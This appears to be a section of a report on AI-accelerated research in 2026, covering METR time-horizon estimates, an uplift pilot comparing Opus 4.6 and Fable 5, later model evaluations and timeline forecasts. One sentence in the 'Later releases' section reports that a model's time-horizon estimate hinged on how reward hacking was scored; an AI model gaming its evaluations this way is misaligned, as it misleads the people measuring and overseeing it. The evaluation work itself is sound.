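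Results from future models could help distinguish these explanations. If a single change in training methods caused the speedup, progress should continue at the new, faster rate. If AI assistance is the main cause, the rate should keep rising as the assistants improve. One year of data is not enough to tell the two apart.

The answer strongly affects forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's estimate largely at face value and now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

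Anthropic's engineers are also producing more code, though this is a poor measure of research progress. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

### People working with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5

An experiment can measure a newer model's benefit more directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to either Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

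Random assignment prevents better engineers from choosing the newer model, a common problem that could be mistaken for an effect of the model itself. People also often take on harder work when their tools improve, which would distort the comparison if the task weren't fixed.

The pilot compares two AI models, so it can't show how much either one speeds people up compared with working without AI. A time ratio also doesn't measure how much better the final script was. Suppose each doubling of working time cuts the script's runtime by 10%, and Fable 5 makes people 1.8 times as fast throughout. After eight hours, the Fable 5 group's script would run in about 9% less time than the other group's. If each doubling cut the runtime by 40%, the difference would be about 36%.

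The task is also an optimisation problem with a clear score, a kind of work on which Claude models have improved especially fast. The same study might find a much smaller speed-up if the task were choosing research questions. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its main research.

### Later releases

Models released after Opus 4.6 kept improving, but METR's old tasks became less useful for measuring by how much. Estimates of time horizons above 16 hours were already unreliable by May. In June, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Relying partly on information from Anthropic, METR judged the model a "roughly on-trend" advance. It also thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6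 Sol depended mostly on how METR scored reward hacking.

METR then relied more on other evidence. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) mainly used information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Later that month, METR (2026) examined whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR (2026) also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun and information from Anthropic.

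By November, METR had longer tasks, and the best-known estimate of GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was about a work week. If the horizon had kept doubling every two months, as it did between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, it would have grown about 30-fold from February to November, to some 360 hours, or nine work weeks. Growth evidently followed the longer trend of about tenfold per year instead. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January update, had already found that rate, but it forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027 as companies became less able to shift more computing power to reinforcement learning.

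Cotra's forecasts also show how hard it is to extrapolate from one release. After Opus 4.6, the Planned Obsolescence post raised the January forecast from 24 hours to more than 100. The work week reported in November falls between the two forecasts.

The same post gives a reason horizons could soon grow faster without a matching gain in ability. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide, but people usually split projects that last several months into parts that take days or weeks. An agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by dividing them among copies of itself. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

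Higher benchmark scores have not yet made agents reliable enough for ordinary staff work. The models that fell short in Hong's test included the two that scored highest on Epoch's index.
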